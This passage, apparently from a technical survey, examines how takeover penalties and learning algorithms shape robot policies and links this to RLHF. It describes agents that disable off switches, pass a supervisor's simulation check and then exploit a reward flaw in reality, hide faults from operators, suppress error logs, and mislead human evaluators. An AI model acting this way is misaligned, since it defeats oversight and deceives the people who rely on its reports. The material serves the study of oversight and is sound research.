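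Limited exploration has a similar effect. As Gupta and Joshi explain, a policy can exploit a systematic error only if it triggers the error often enough for training to reinforce the behavior. A method like RIFT therefore makes new hidden faults less likely, but it can preserve faults the prior policy already has. For a robot that trains for an hour or two, those existing faults are probably the greater danger. Engineers can look for them before training by examining the glasses that the prior policy has handled.

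## Situations in which taking over is difficult

An operator can see a fault coming and still not take over, because doing so might make things worse. Suppose the arm is carrying a full pan of soup, slightly tilted. If the arm jerks when the operator grabs the knob, the soup spills.

Takeover cost is what it costs the operator to take over in a given state, in effort, time and risk of making things worse. A sensible operator takes over when the harm they expect to prevent exceeds this cost:

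p × L > C(s),

where p is the chance that the robot causes a loss if the operator does nothing, L is the size of that loss, and C(s) is the takeover cost in state s.

Suppose a robot arm has a 30% chance of making a mistake with a loss of 10, so the expected loss from letting it continue is 3. While the pan is still on the stove, taking over has an expected loss of 1, so the operator should take over. Once the arm is holding the pan over the counter, the risk of a spill raises the expected loss from taking over to 4, so the operator should let the arm continue.

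The operator tolerates a risk of up to 10% with the pan on the stove and up to 40% with the pan in the air. An objective like RLIF's gives the robot −1 in the first situation and 0 in the second. If takeovers always prevent the mistake, the owner loses 1 on average in the first situation and 3 in the second. Training can therefore favor the state with three times the average loss, even though the operator noticed the danger and chose correctly both times.

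RLIF's operator model uses the same tolerance δ in every state, so it can't represent operators who tolerate more when taking over is harder. If tolerance does rise with difficulty, the bound on lost performance has to use the largest δ among the states the robot can reach, so a few states where taking over is difficult can make the bound useless.

An operator who anticipates that taking over will be hard once the arm is holding the full pan would weaken the effect, because they can step in before the arm lifts it. The penalty then falls on the action that leads to the difficult state, so the policy no longer gains an advantage by going there. But the people recorded by Teegavarapu and colleagues mostly reacted once progress had stalled, and Yin and colleagues used an operator rule that excluded preemptive corrections.

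Operators may also postpone a takeover. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, one participant waited 10 to 20 seconds when the robot was stuck against a wall, because it sometimes freed itself. An operator watching the soup might wait until the arm has put the pan down. If they take over then, the penalty goes to an action taken after the danger had passed.

### What makes a takeover costly

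Taking over is harder when the robot is holding an object, because stopping no longer makes the situation safe. If an arm stops while holding a tilted pan of soup, the soup may keep spilling. Remote driving is easier in this respect because, according to *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025), a self-driving car will typically be in a minimal-risk state, probably a standstill, when a remote operator takes control.

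Taking over is difficult when the robot is in contact with a surface, because a small position error can produce a large force. In *Improving dependability in robotized bolting operations* (Pagliara, Petrone and colleagues, 2025), a robot arm pushed a socket onto a misaligned bolt. With a rigid controller, the force peaked at 163 newtons on average and triggered a safety stop in all 20 runs. With a controller that yields under pressure, the peak was 50 newtons and no run triggered a stop. The movements were scripted, but an operator whose first command is slightly off would also press the robot against the surface.

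Handing over control takes time. In 20 further trials, Pagliara and colleagues measured 3 to 10 seconds between stopping the robot and gaining effective control through a stylus that transmits forces to the hand. All 20 measurements come from one experienced operator, so other people may need longer. For comparison, a review of drivers sitting in their own cars, *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), found mean takeover times between 0.69 and 19.79 seconds, averaging 2.72 seconds across studies.

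The work after the handover can take much longer. Pagliara and colleagues cite a study of remote bolting at JET, an experimental fusion reactor, where individual delays lasted from 12 seconds to over 10 minutes, mostly because of small misalignments. In their own 20 trials, the operator tightened the bolt 19 times. In the remaining trial, the robot collided with itself and the operator did not notice, so a takeover can also introduce a new fault.

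Communication delay slows control further. In *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (2025), people steering a mobile robot did not slow down significantly until the delay rose from 200 to 300 milliseconds. The bolting trials ran over a fast local network, so their times of 3 to 10 seconds include almost no communication delay.

Sometimes the operator has too little time left to prevent the harm. The decision rule then needs another factor, the chance q that a takeover succeeds:

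p × L × q > C(s).

If the pan will tip in two seconds and the handover takes three, q is 0 and a takeover achieves nothing. Even with q = 0.2, the benefit in the example falls from 3 to 0.6, below the 1 needed to justify a takeover.

People do not always follow this rule and sometimes take over too late. In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) asked people supervising a simulated car to rate how late each takeover came, from 1 (a minor mistake) to 4 (a crash that had already happened or that the person could no longer prevent). Late takeovers occurred naturally, because people reacted too slowly or waited to see whether the car would recover.

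Late takeovers also provide worse training data for a policy that copies them, as in RLIF's example of the driver who brakes at the last moment. Zhu and colleagues measured this by training a simulated humanoid with HG-DAgger on equal amounts of data from an artificial expert. The humanoid earned an average reward of 4,165 when the expert took over after a short delay and 3,343 after a long one.

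### When the operator's pose does not match the robot's

An operator with a 3D mouse commands movements, so a takeover can start smoothly from wherever the arm is. With a sensor glove or motion-capture suit, the operator usually commands poses, and the robot's hand copies the operator's hand. The two hands are rarely in the same pose at the moment of takeover.

Suppose the robot has bent a finger joint by 60° around a pan's handle, while the operator's relaxed finger is bent by 20°. If the software switches control directly to the operator's glove, the command changes from 60° to 20° within one control step, so the robot's hand opens and drops the pan.

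*Hand-in-the-Loop* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) calls this a gesture jump. In the tests, an operator established a stable grasp on a drill or a bread clip, let the policy take over, and then switched human control on three times in each trial. Direct switching often made the robot drop the object or let go of the drill's trigger.

Resetting the command reference at takeover removes the jump. The software records both poses at that moment and afterwards passes on only the operator's movement:

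command = robot's pose at takeover + (operator's pose now − operator's pose at takeover).

The first command for the robot's finger is 60° + (20° − 20°) = 60°, so the finger does not move. If the operator then bends their own finger by 5°, the robot's finger goes to 65°. Yin and colleagues use this formula for the robot's hand. *DexHiL* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to the arm, which the operator steers with a handheld cube that a camera tracks.

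With the formula, the operator's finger and the robot's remain 40° apart, so the robot's fingertips may miss each other when the operator pinches thumb and finger together. Li and colleagues used the formula as a baseline. On the bread clip, it reduced the average jump by about 86% compared with direct switching, while their own method reduced it by 99.8%. Their method transfers changes in fingertip position and draws the robot's fingertips toward its thumb when the operator pinches.

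They also tested how well two operators could pick up and place small parts with each method, over ten trials.

| Method | Average time | Failed grasps in ten trials |
|---|---|---|
| Direct switching | 52.9 s | 8 |
| Resetting the reference | 56.7 s | 9 |
| Li and colleagues' method | 42.8 s | 1 |

The operator was already in control when these trials began, so the table shows how well people could work after a takeover and excludes any damage done by the jump. Resetting the reference was no better than direct switching in these trials, which Li and colleagues attribute to drift during fast motions and awkward finger positions.

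Other systems reduce the mismatch before or during the switch. In *Human-Robot Copilot for Data-Efficient Imitation Learning* (2026), the operator holds a small leader arm that follows the robot while the policy is in control, so the two already match when the operator takes over. One setup in *I3L* (2026) shifts gradually from the policy's command to the operator's over two seconds. This is gentle on the grasp, but after one second the operator's command still has only half the weight, which could be too little if the pan is about to tip.

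Humanoid robots are harder to take over because the operator has to match the pose of the robot's whole body. In *ROVE* (2026), a supervisor paused the policy while an operator in motion-capture equipment imitated the robot's pose as closely as possible. A filter smoothed the switch, but even skilled operators hesitated afterwards, pulled the hand back or needed time to adapt.

A policy trained to copy these takeovers with HG-DAgger succeeded less often than the starting policy at both erasing a whiteboard and putting bread into a toaster, and it often hesitated as the operators had. Pose mismatch is one likely cause, along with missing touch feedback, joint limits and an imperfect mapping from human to robot movements. *ROVE*, from XPENG Robotics, cut the pauses out of the recordings before training, so the data do not show how long the takeovers took.

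A better interface can change which faults the operator stops. If it reduces the effort of taking over the soup pan from 4 to 1, the operator will step in at a 30% risk, and the robot will receive a penalty there too.

### Why a robot may spend time in these states

The task may require states in which taking over is difficult. Moving the soup across the counter requires holding the pan in the air, and a careful human demonstrator would hold it there for about as long as a good robot would.

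A policy can also reach states where taking over is difficult through ordinary errors. It may lift the pan too early because it copied the demonstrations imprecisely, or move too fast because its task reward favors speed. These errors would occur even if takeovers carried no penalty.

The takeover penalty may also make states in which taking over is difficult more frequent, because the robot receives fewer penalties in them. Yin and colleagues feared that a penalty in the reward would teach a robot to avoid harmless states, including approaches through free space. Taking over is usually easiest during these approaches, so a robot that avoids them might spend more time in contact with things.

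A driving experiment by Zhu and colleagues shows how easily one could confuse drift with an effect of the penalty. They tested Expert Intervention Learning, Spencer and colleagues' method, which treats states without a takeover as good enough. Of the five methods compared on a simulated highway, it produced the fastest car, which crashed or left the road in every run. The car trained with HG-DAgger did so in 85% of runs, and the car trained with Zhu and colleagues' own method did so in 34%.

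Zhu and colleagues attribute a car's driving too fast for anyone to react to late takeovers. People often took over after a mistake had already begun, so the method treated some of the states before the takeover as good. This explanation is simpler than the car having learned to escape supervision, though it may look that way. Late takeovers may not be the only cause. When Zhu and colleagues removed a term that keeps their own method's cost estimates realistic, its car drove even faster and crashed or left the road in 99% of runs.

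### An experiment to tell the explanations apart

Researchers could train the same robot with and without the takeover penalty, keeping everything else the same, and compare how often each version visits states in which taking over is difficult. The operator would supervise both versions under the same rule, and both would learn from the corrections.

Before training, researchers would have to identify the states in which taking over is difficult. They would have to do this without using the takeover rate, because it is low both in those states and in states where the robot is safe. One way is to tell the operator at random moments to take over, then record how long the takeover takes and how often the robot drops something. Researchers can relate these results to quantities they can measure in every episode, such as the load in the gripper, the contact force and the time left before a collision.

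After training, both versions should run without takeovers, except for emergency stops, because a takeover would shorten the robot's time in a difficult state. The table gives invented results for the share of time spent in difficult states.

| Explanation | Human demonstrations | Trained without the penalty | Trained with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task requires these states | 20% | 20% | 20% |
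| The policy drifts into them | 20% | 35% | 35% |
| The penalty makes them more frequent | 20% | 20% | 35% |

More than one explanation can be true at once. For example, if the policy drifts into these states and the penalty makes them even more frequent, all three columns would differ. Each version would also need several training runs, because results can vary by chance.

A higher share of situations in which taking over is difficult would not by itself show that the penalty taught the robot to avoid takeovers. If the penalty helps the robot lift the pan in 90% of episodes instead of 45%, the robot will hold a pan over the counter twice as often, even if it carries the pan the same way. The comparison should therefore include only episodes that reach the same stage of the task. Researchers should also count faults, since the robot might prefer contact with a surface only because it steadies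 the arm.

Another version could keep the penalty but give the operator an interface that makes taking over easy everywhere. If the robot had been spending extra time in states where taking over was difficult, and did so because operators rarely stepped in there, it should now spend less time in those states.

The closest existing comparison comes from Yin and colleagues, who trained WHIRL with and without its term for predicted takeovers. They reported the share of steps under human control, which could fall because the robot became safer or because it spent more time in states where taking over was hard. Their setup was unlikely to produce a large effect, because the operator followed a fixed rule that ignored how hard a takeover would be, and the reset formula made takeovers smoother. None of the robot studies described so far shows that a takeover penalty made states where taking over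 is hard more frequent, so this remains a prediction.

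## Which learning methods give a policy a reason to avoid takeovers

A robot's response to takeovers depends on how its learning algorithm treats them. Under the same operator, one robot may drift toward states where the operator rarely steps in, while another keeps behaving as if there were no operator.

An explicit penalty for takeovers, such as RLIF's −1, gives a policy a reason to avoid them. Takeovers can also give it a reason by reducing its other rewards. Suppose an arm earns a reward of 1 for each glass it racks and has ten glasses left. If the operator stops it for the rest of the session, it loses up to 10, even without a penalty for takeovers.

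### Learning as if nobody will step in

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) illustrates this loss with a warehouse robot. The robot gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. Half the time it rains, and a person has to shut the robot down and carry it indoors, so it gets no reward. A trip outside therefore earns 0.5 on average, less than sorting, and the robot learns to stay indoors. The shutdowns change what the robot learns even though the reward function is correct and the robot does nothing wrong outside.

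Their remedy is to treat a shutdown as a temporary change in the robot's own behavior. An interruption policy, such as standing still, replaces the robot's policy for a few steps. They call an algorithm safely interruptible if the policy it learns approaches the one that would be best if nobody interrupted the robot again, no matter how often people have interrupted it before.

Whether an algorithm has this property depends on what it assumes about the robot's next action. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard ways of learning the value of each action. After every step, both move the estimate for the latest action toward a target:

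Q-learning target = r + γ max Q(s′,a′)

Sarsa target = r + γ Q(s′, the action executed next).

Here s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over all actions a′ available there. Q-learning updates its estimates as if the robot will take the best available action next, even if the operator is about to prevent it. Sarsa uses the action that followed, even if an operator imposed it, so its estimates become lower for states where people often interrupt the robot.

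Orseau and Armstrong use a two-state task to prove that the learning method matters. In the first state, the robot can repeat a job with a reward of 0.9 per step, or it can get a reward of 1 and move to the second state. There it can get 1 again, unless an interruption forces it to take an action with a reward of 0. With a discount factor of γ = 0.5, repeating the job forever is worth 0.9/(1 − 0.5) = 1.8. Moving on is worth 2 without interruptions, but no more than 1.75 if they happen at least half the time. Even with these interruptions, Q-learning learns to move on, while Sarsa learns to stay in the first state, where nobody interrupts it. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if its target uses an action drawn from the robot's own policy instead of the one the operator imposed.

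The proof for Q-learning requires the robot to keep trying every action in every state, which it can't do if the operator always stops it at the same point. Orseau and Armstrong therefore let the stop button fail some of the time early in training. In one schedule that satisfies the proof, the button works with probability 1 − 1/√n after n visits to a state. One press in ten still fails after 100 visits, which would be hard to accept on a robot arm that can injure someone.

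### Which objectives respond to overrides

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extends this analysis to any process that changes a robot's actions, including takeovers, safety filters and worn-out motors. The standard model of reinforcement learning is a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving between states, a reward R(s,a) and a discount factor. A modified-action Markov decision process adds a function P_A(a | π, s), the probability that action a is executed in state s when the robot's policy is π. If nothing interferes, P_A equals the policy's probability of choosing that action, π(a|s).

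For an operator with takeover rule φ, the function is

P_A(a | π, s) = π(a|s)(1 − φ(s,a)) + h(a|s) Σ π(b|s)φ(s,b), summed over all actions b,

where h(a|s) is the probability that the operator chooses action a. Suppose a policy lowers the glass into the slot 70% of the time and onto the edge 30% of the time. If the operator always stops the second action and lowers the glass into the slot, the executed action is correct 100% of the time, although the policy is still wrong 30% of the time.

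Langlois and Everitt distinguish two ways a learning method can favor policies that get around such overrides. A method with an adversarial state incentive favors policies that steer toward states where overrides constrain them less, for example by disabling an off switch. An arm that spends extra time holding a full pan would fit this incentive. A method with an adversarial policy incentive favors policies whose actions do not trigger an override in the current state, or whose structure looks harmless to a supervisor who inspects it. An arm that scrapes glasses on the far side would fit this second incentive.

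Direct reward maximization gives a policy both incentives. A method of this kind, such as an evolution strategy, tries out whole policies, adds up the reward each one earns and favors those with the highest totals. It ignores how a policy earned its total, so it can favor any behavior that avoids an override that would lower the reward.

Q-learning solves the Bellman optimality equation,

Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ E[max Q(s′,a′)],

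where E averages over the possible next states. P_A does not appear in this equation. Its solution is therefore the best policy for a world without overrides, and the method has neither incentive.

Standard Sarsa learns from executed actions, which creates only the state incentive. It accounts for later overrides when it estimates an action's value, but it assumes that the action the robot is choosing now won't be overridden. Langlois and Everitt call this version Empirical Sarsa. The version they call Virtual Sarsa draws the next action from the robot's own policy and, like Q-learning, creates neither incentive.

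### What the agents learned under oversight

To test the theory, Langlois and Everitt built a task in which an agent asks to work either in a simulation or in reality, and gets the other setting 10% of the time. The reward for completing the task is 0 in simulation and 2 in reality. Exploiting a flaw in the reward adds 1 in either setting. Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor checks what its policy would do in simulation. If the policy would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real attempt and the agent receives a penalty of 3.

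All 100 training runs of each algorithm ended with the same policy. The average rewards in the table follow from the rules of the task.

| Algorithm | Requested setting | Action in simulation | Action attempted in reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploit | Exploit (aborted) | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploit | Exploit (aborted) | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploit | Exploit (aborted) | 0.6 |
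| Evolution strategy | Reality | Complete | Exploit | 2.7 |

An honest policy that requested reality and completed the task in both settings would have averaged 1.8. The evolution strategy beat this by passing the check in simulation and exploiting the flaw in reality, although it had no model of the supervisor and only kept variants that scored well. It needed orders of magnitude more training data than the other methods.

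Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa received the least reward, but Langlois and Everitt call them arguably the best choices here because they make the flaw in the reward obvious to the supervisor. If a robot's learning method ignores takeovers, the policy has no reason to hide faults from the operator, so the takeover rate remains more trustworthy. But the operator may have to keep correcting the same fault, which is the work that takeover penalties are meant to reduce.

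Another drawback of methods that ignore an operator's overrides is that they can also ignore damage that leaves the robot unable to carry out its chosen actions. Two smaller tasks illustrate this. In the first, a supervisor could stop an agent on its way to a goal unless the agent had pressed a button that disabled the off switch. Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy learned to press the button, but Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa did not. In the second, the agent could pick up a small reward by drinking whisky, after which 90% of its actions were replaced by random ones. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa learned to drink it, while the other two avoided it.

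The same algorithm can ignore takeovers or account for them, depending on which action engineers record. Suppose the arm tries to lower a glass onto the edge and the operator steers it into the slot. If the software stores the operator's motion as the action, Q-learning learns the value of that motion and ignores the takeover. If it stores the arm's attempted action with the good result, Q-learning treats the takeover as part of how the world responds to that action.

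The convergence proofs cover agents that store a separate value for every state and action and keep trying them all indefinitely. Robots use neural networks and limited data, so the results suggest what incentives they have but don't guarantee it. In a separate test, REINFORCE, a simple method that directly adjusts a policy's action probabilities, behaved differently from all four algorithms. Langlois and Everitt left the explanation to future work.

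### A penalty restores the incentive

All of these results assume that the reward R(s,a) does not depend on whether the operator takes over. RLIF breaks this assumption on purpose. With a penalty of 1 for each takeover, the average reward for an action becomes

R(s,a) − φ(s,a),

or just −φ(s,a) if there is no task reward. Q-learning still ignores how the operator's steering changes the outcome, but it now maximizes a reward that contains the takeovers themselves. It therefore favors actions that are less likely to trigger a takeover and states from which few takeovers follow.

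With Q-learning and no shutdown penalty, the warehouse robot goes outside because it values carrying in a box at 1 and sorting at 0.6. If each shutdown also carries a penalty of 1, and shutdowns happen on half its trips, going outside is worth 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the robot stays indoors. Any penalty above 0.8 keeps it there. Q-learning solves the problem of lost reward, but it doesn't remove the effect of a penalty that the engineers added.

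WHIRL keeps its takeover term out of the reward, so it gives the robot no reason to plan a route around the operator.

*Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* (Peng, Liu and Zhou, 2025) presents a different design, PVP4Real, which was used to train a four-legged robot and a wheeled delivery robot within 15 minutes each. The paper's stated goal includes minimizing human intervention. At each takeover step, the method pushes the value of the operator's action toward +1 and that of the robot's rejected action toward −1. The method uses no other reward, and earlier actions get their values from the Q-learning target with r = 0.

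Because that target uses the best next action, the step before a takeover gets its value from the operator's +1 instead of the robot's −1. With γ = 0.99, the target for that step is about 0.99. The method therefore discourages the rejected action but gives the robot no reason to avoid the state where the takeover happened. It even makes such states attractive, because the positive values come from them. This is reasonable if the robot has learned to act there as the operator did. In simulated driving with an artificial expert, PVP4Real completed the task more often than HACO and Expert Intervention Learning, with less expert intervention.

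### When a takeover ends the episode

With an emergency stop, the operator ends the attempt and never steers the robot. The learning software then needs to know whether the task was over at that point or whether only the recording stopped. Reinforcement learning calls the first case termination and the second truncation. The difference is one term in the target for the robot's last action:

termination: target = −e

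truncation: target = −e + γV(s′),

where e is 1 if the operator stopped the robot and 0 otherwise, and V(s′) is the estimated value of continuing from the next state.

Suppose the rest of a flight is worth 50 and γ = 0.99. If a human stops an action, the target for that action is −1 + 0.99 × 50 = 48.5 when the stop is treated as truncation, and −1 when it is treated as termination. Termination therefore adds a hidden penalty of 49.5 to the explicit penalty of 1, so removing the explicit penalty would hardly change the robot's incentive.

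Pronovost and colleagues tested this in Lunar Lander. They started from a prior policy, marked each emergency stop as a termination, and set the takeover penalty to zero. The policy learned to avoid takeovers and its success rate collapsed, even though their method, with no added reward, should have kept it close to the prior policy. This happened because ending the episode cut off all the other rewards in the objective, including those for staying close to the prior policy, and that loss outweighed everything else.

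The engineers fixed this by marking emergency stops as truncations. Training then no longer treats a stop as if nothing valuable could have followed, and the engineers can set the size of the penalty themselves. RIFT's theory also requires truncation, because it assumes that the rules for moving between states stay the same, and a termination changes them.

However, truncation can leave V(s′) far too high. If the operator always stops the arm just before a glass hits the rack, the data contain no collisions and nothing that happens afterward, so V(s′) is a guess based on other states. The explicit penalty has to make up for that error.

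Designers can also deliberately end the episode at a takeover, as with Wayve's car, which had to avoid takeovers to keep earning reward. The hidden penalty for termination can become a bonus if the robot loses a little reward on every step. If the rest of the episode is worth −20, for example, a termination spares the robot a loss of 19.8, which gives it a reason to provoke the operator into stopping it.

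### Imitation and selection by engineers

HG-DAgger gives a policy no reason to avoid takeovers. Training makes the operator's action more likely at each takeover step, and the update contains no estimate of what will happen later. Even if carrying glasses behind the rack reduced the number of takeovers, the update would not reward the policy for it.

The incentive can return in a weak form when the policy also copies the robot's own actions. Suppose an arm places 40% of glasses cleanly, scrapes 30% where the operator can see it, and scrapes the other 30% on the far side. The operator stops 90% of the visible scrapes and 10% of the hidden ones. If engineers drop the stopped attempts and train a new policy to copy the rest, the new policy will place about 57% cleanly, scrape 4% visibly and scrape 39% on the far side. The share of hidden scrapes grows even though the policy only imitates and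 receives no penalty. Sirius filters its data in a similar way but also gives half the weight to the operator's corrections, which would reduce the effect.

Engineers can also add an incentive outside the learning method when they choose which policies to keep. Pronovost and colleagues mention that training could, for example, stop once the takeover rate falls below some threshold. Under that rule, a policy that has learned to hide its faults may look finished sooner than one that is still fixing them.

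If a team trains five versions of a policy by imitation, keeps the one with the fewest takeovers, and trains the next five from it, the team is running a small evolution strategy by hand. Langlois and Everitt's analysis of direct reward maximization applies to this outer loop, with low takeover rates as the reward. The loop therefore has both incentives, even though the imitation algorithm has neither.

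With so few versions per round, the selection pressure is probably weak. Selection can only act on differences that training happens to produce, and the evolution strategy in the oversight experiment needed very large amounts of data to find its trick. The pressure grows if the team repeats the process for many rounds or compares hundreds of versions.

### Policies that invite takeovers

Removing every reason to avoid takeovers can leave a robot with a reason to seek them. Suppose an arm earns a reward of 1 for each glass placed in the rack, even if the operator places it. On a difficult slot, the arm succeeds 80% of the time and the operator always succeeds. The arm then earns 1 if it stops above the slot and waits for help, but an average of only 0.8 if it tries to place the glass itself. With a penalty of 0.1 per takeover, waiting still earns more, at 0.9. The penalty has to exceed 0.2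 before trying earns more than waiting.

In *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2021) present EGPO, a method they tested in simulated driving. An automated expert watches the learning policy and takes over when the policy chooses an action the expert would have been unlikely to choose. Peng, Li and colleagues designed EGPO to limit these takeovers. They warn that without a limit, the policy can learn to act dangerously all the time so that the expert keeps driving. The policy then earns a high reward during training but can't finish the task alone.

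Langlois and Everitt's point about recording suggests that a dangerous action could look valuable if the software credits it with the safe driving that followed. An algorithm that scores whole episodes by their total reward would have the same problem.

EGPO sets a limit C on the discounted number of time steps under expert control in an episode and maximizes

Σ γᵗrₜ − λ(Σ γᵗcₜ − C),

where cₜ is 1 when the expert is in control and 0 otherwise. Training adjusts λ, the price of a takeover step, and raises it when the policy exceeds the limit. A simple adjustment rule made training unstable, so EGPO uses a PID controller, which responds to the current excess, its accumulated total and its rate of change. In principle, the price can fall to zero once the policy is within the limit. That leaves less reason to avoid the last few takeovers than RLIF's fixed penalty does, and those few may be the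 ones the operator most needs to make.

HACO, introduced by Li, Peng and Zhou (2022) in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, replaces the automated expert with a person and removes the task reward. It learns a value for each action by raising the values of the person's actions and lowering those of the actions they replaced. These values describe driving by the car and the person together, so a policy that maximizes them can fail without the person. Li and colleagues give the example of a car that drives off the road whenever it is near the edge, which forces the person to take over and demonstrate. They report that their ablation study, which tests the method with parts removed, illustrates this problem.

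They therefore subtract a second learned value, the expected sum of future takeover costs. The cost of a takeover is

C = 1 − cos(robot's action, operator's action),

where an action is a vector of steering and acceleration, and the cosine measures how closely the two vectors point in the same direction. The cost is 0 if the directions match, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they are opposite. HACO charges it only at the first step of a takeover.

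Li and colleagues also tried a fixed penalty of 1, which worked less well. Because people react late, a fixed penalty can punish a car that is already steering back to safety. The cosine penalty is almost zero if the car is already doing what the person would do.

But the cosine doesn't measure how strong an action is. If the car is braking gently in a straight line and the person takes over to brake hard, both actions point in the same direction, so the policy gets no penalty for the takeover, even if gentle braking would have ended in a crash.

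## The parallel with language models trained on human approval

Engineers who train language models have a similar problem, because no program can measure how good most answers are. Their standard solution is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. A separate neural network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices by giving each answer a score. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to give answers that score higher. Christiano and colleagues used this method for their simulated robots, including the hand that only appeared to grasp its object.

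The usual model of a human rater is

P(rater prefers A to B) = σ(β(G(A) − G(B))),

where G is the true value of an answer, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), and β is how reliably the rater picks the better answer. If A is better by 1 and β = 2, the rater chooses A 88% of the time. With enough comparisons, engineers can recover G up to a constant, which is all they need to find the best policy.

The formula assumes that the rater can see everything that affects G. If an answer contains a mistake that raters can't spot, it scores as well as a correct answer. Similarly, a robot arm that cracks a glass without anyone noticing gets the same reward as one that sets it down gently.

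### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, work out what RLHF teaches when the evaluator sees only an observation o, such as a log file, and has to guess what really happened. If B(s|o) is the probability the evaluator gives to a course of events s after seeing o, the value they perceive is

G_obs = Σ B(s|o) G(s), summed over every s the evaluator considers possible.

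RLHF then maximizes the average of G_obs instead of the average of G. The evaluator's overestimation error is the amount by which G_obs exceeds G, and their underestimation error is the amount by which it falls short. Lang and colleagues use these errors to define two failures, each relative to a reference policy:

- Deceptive inflation: the policy has a higher average overestimation error and a higher average G_obs.
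- Overjustification: the policy has a lower average underestimation error and a lower average G.

Their examples involve an assistant that installs software while the evaluator reads only the log. In this version, which uses invented numbers, the installation succeeds half the time. A success is worth 10. A failure is worth −5 if the assistant reports the error and −8 if it suppresses the message, because the user finds out later. The assistant therefore averages 2.5 if it reports errors and only 1 if it suppresses them.

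A suppressed failure leaves an empty log. Suppose the evaluator thinks an empty log means a 75% chance that the assistant never tried the installation, which is worth 0, and a 25% chance that it hid an error, which is worth −8. The empty log then looks worth −2, so suppressing errors appears to be worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−2) = 4. RLHF therefore favors this form of deceptive inflation over honest reporting. The advantage disappears if the evaluator puts the chance of a hidden error above 62.5%.

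Too much suspicion causes the other failure. Suppose the installation always works and normally leaves the log empty, but the evaluator believes there is only a 40% chance that the assistant did anything. Work worth 10 then looks worth 4. If the assistant prints a long report that the user has to scroll past, the true value drops to 9, but the evaluator now sees all of it. RLHF favors the report, so the assistant gives up 1 unit of true value to raise the apparent value from 4 to 9.

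Lang and colleagues prove that if the policy that scores highest under RLHF is not truly the best, it must show at least one of these failures when compared with any truly best policy that scores lower under RLHF. The proof assumes that RLHF has unlimited comparisons and that the same events always produce the same observation.

The theorem does not cover takeovers, because an operator doesn't compare two finished attempts. Robots could still show both failures. An arm that scrapes glasses on the side the operator can't see appears to work better than it does. An arm that holds each glass up to the camera before racking it may reassure a nervous operator and avoid unnecessary takeovers, but it racks fewer glasses per hour.

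Giving the learning algorithm information about what the evaluator can see and believes helps only partly. In four small tests by Lang and colleagues, ordinary RLHF never found the best policy, while a version with this information found it in three, once by luck. In the remaining test, a successful installation looked the same whether or not the assistant had suppressed errors, so the algorithm couldn't learn how bad suppression was from any number of comparisons. Similarly, engineers who know that the operator can't see the far side of a glass can ignore the operator's silence about it, but they still don't know whether that side is scraped.

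### Wrong answers that people accept

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested human evaluators on two tasks. In the reading task, a language model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. Each task used 250 questions. The evaluators did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

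For the reading task, Wen and colleagues trained one reward model on judgments of similar arguments and another on general chatbot preferences. For the programming task, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests available, which resembled the tests their evaluators tended to write. The false positive rate in the table is the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted, counting only questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

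| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task judgments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After training on human approval, the model's answers were hardly more correct, but its invented evidence was more convincing and its wrong programs were harder to read. One program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, while the model's program for the same problem before this training had passed 58.3%.

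Chandna, Fluri and Carroll's *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* later found that the code for the reading task cut the stories so short that 86 to 88% of the questions were impossible to answer, and that the reward models never saw the stories. The language model therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, and could raise its score mainly by making its answers sound convincing.

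Chandna and colleagues repeated the experiment that used chatbot preferences, with full stories and a newer language model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories short, as in the original experiment, the newer model learned little, but its reward no longer rose at the expense of accuracy, so the cuts alone don't explain the original result. They did not repeat the human evaluations or the other two experiments, though they found that the software had also cut about a third of the programming problems. They say the original team considers the limited information a realistic part of the design.

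The people in the original experiment accepted more wrong answers. But the reading results show what RLHF can do when the model mostly can't produce good work, so they are weak evidence about ordinary RLHF. The same distinction matters for robots. If an arm's camera can't show the slot, the policy can't learn to place glasses accurately, but it can still learn that hovering brings fewer takeovers than lowering the glass. If the camera shows the slot clearly, the policy can also avoid takeovers by placing the glass correctly.

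### Training on users' reactions

Many companies also collect ratings from the people who use their models. These ratings resemble takeovers more closely than comparisons by paid raters do, because people give them during ordinary use. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models.

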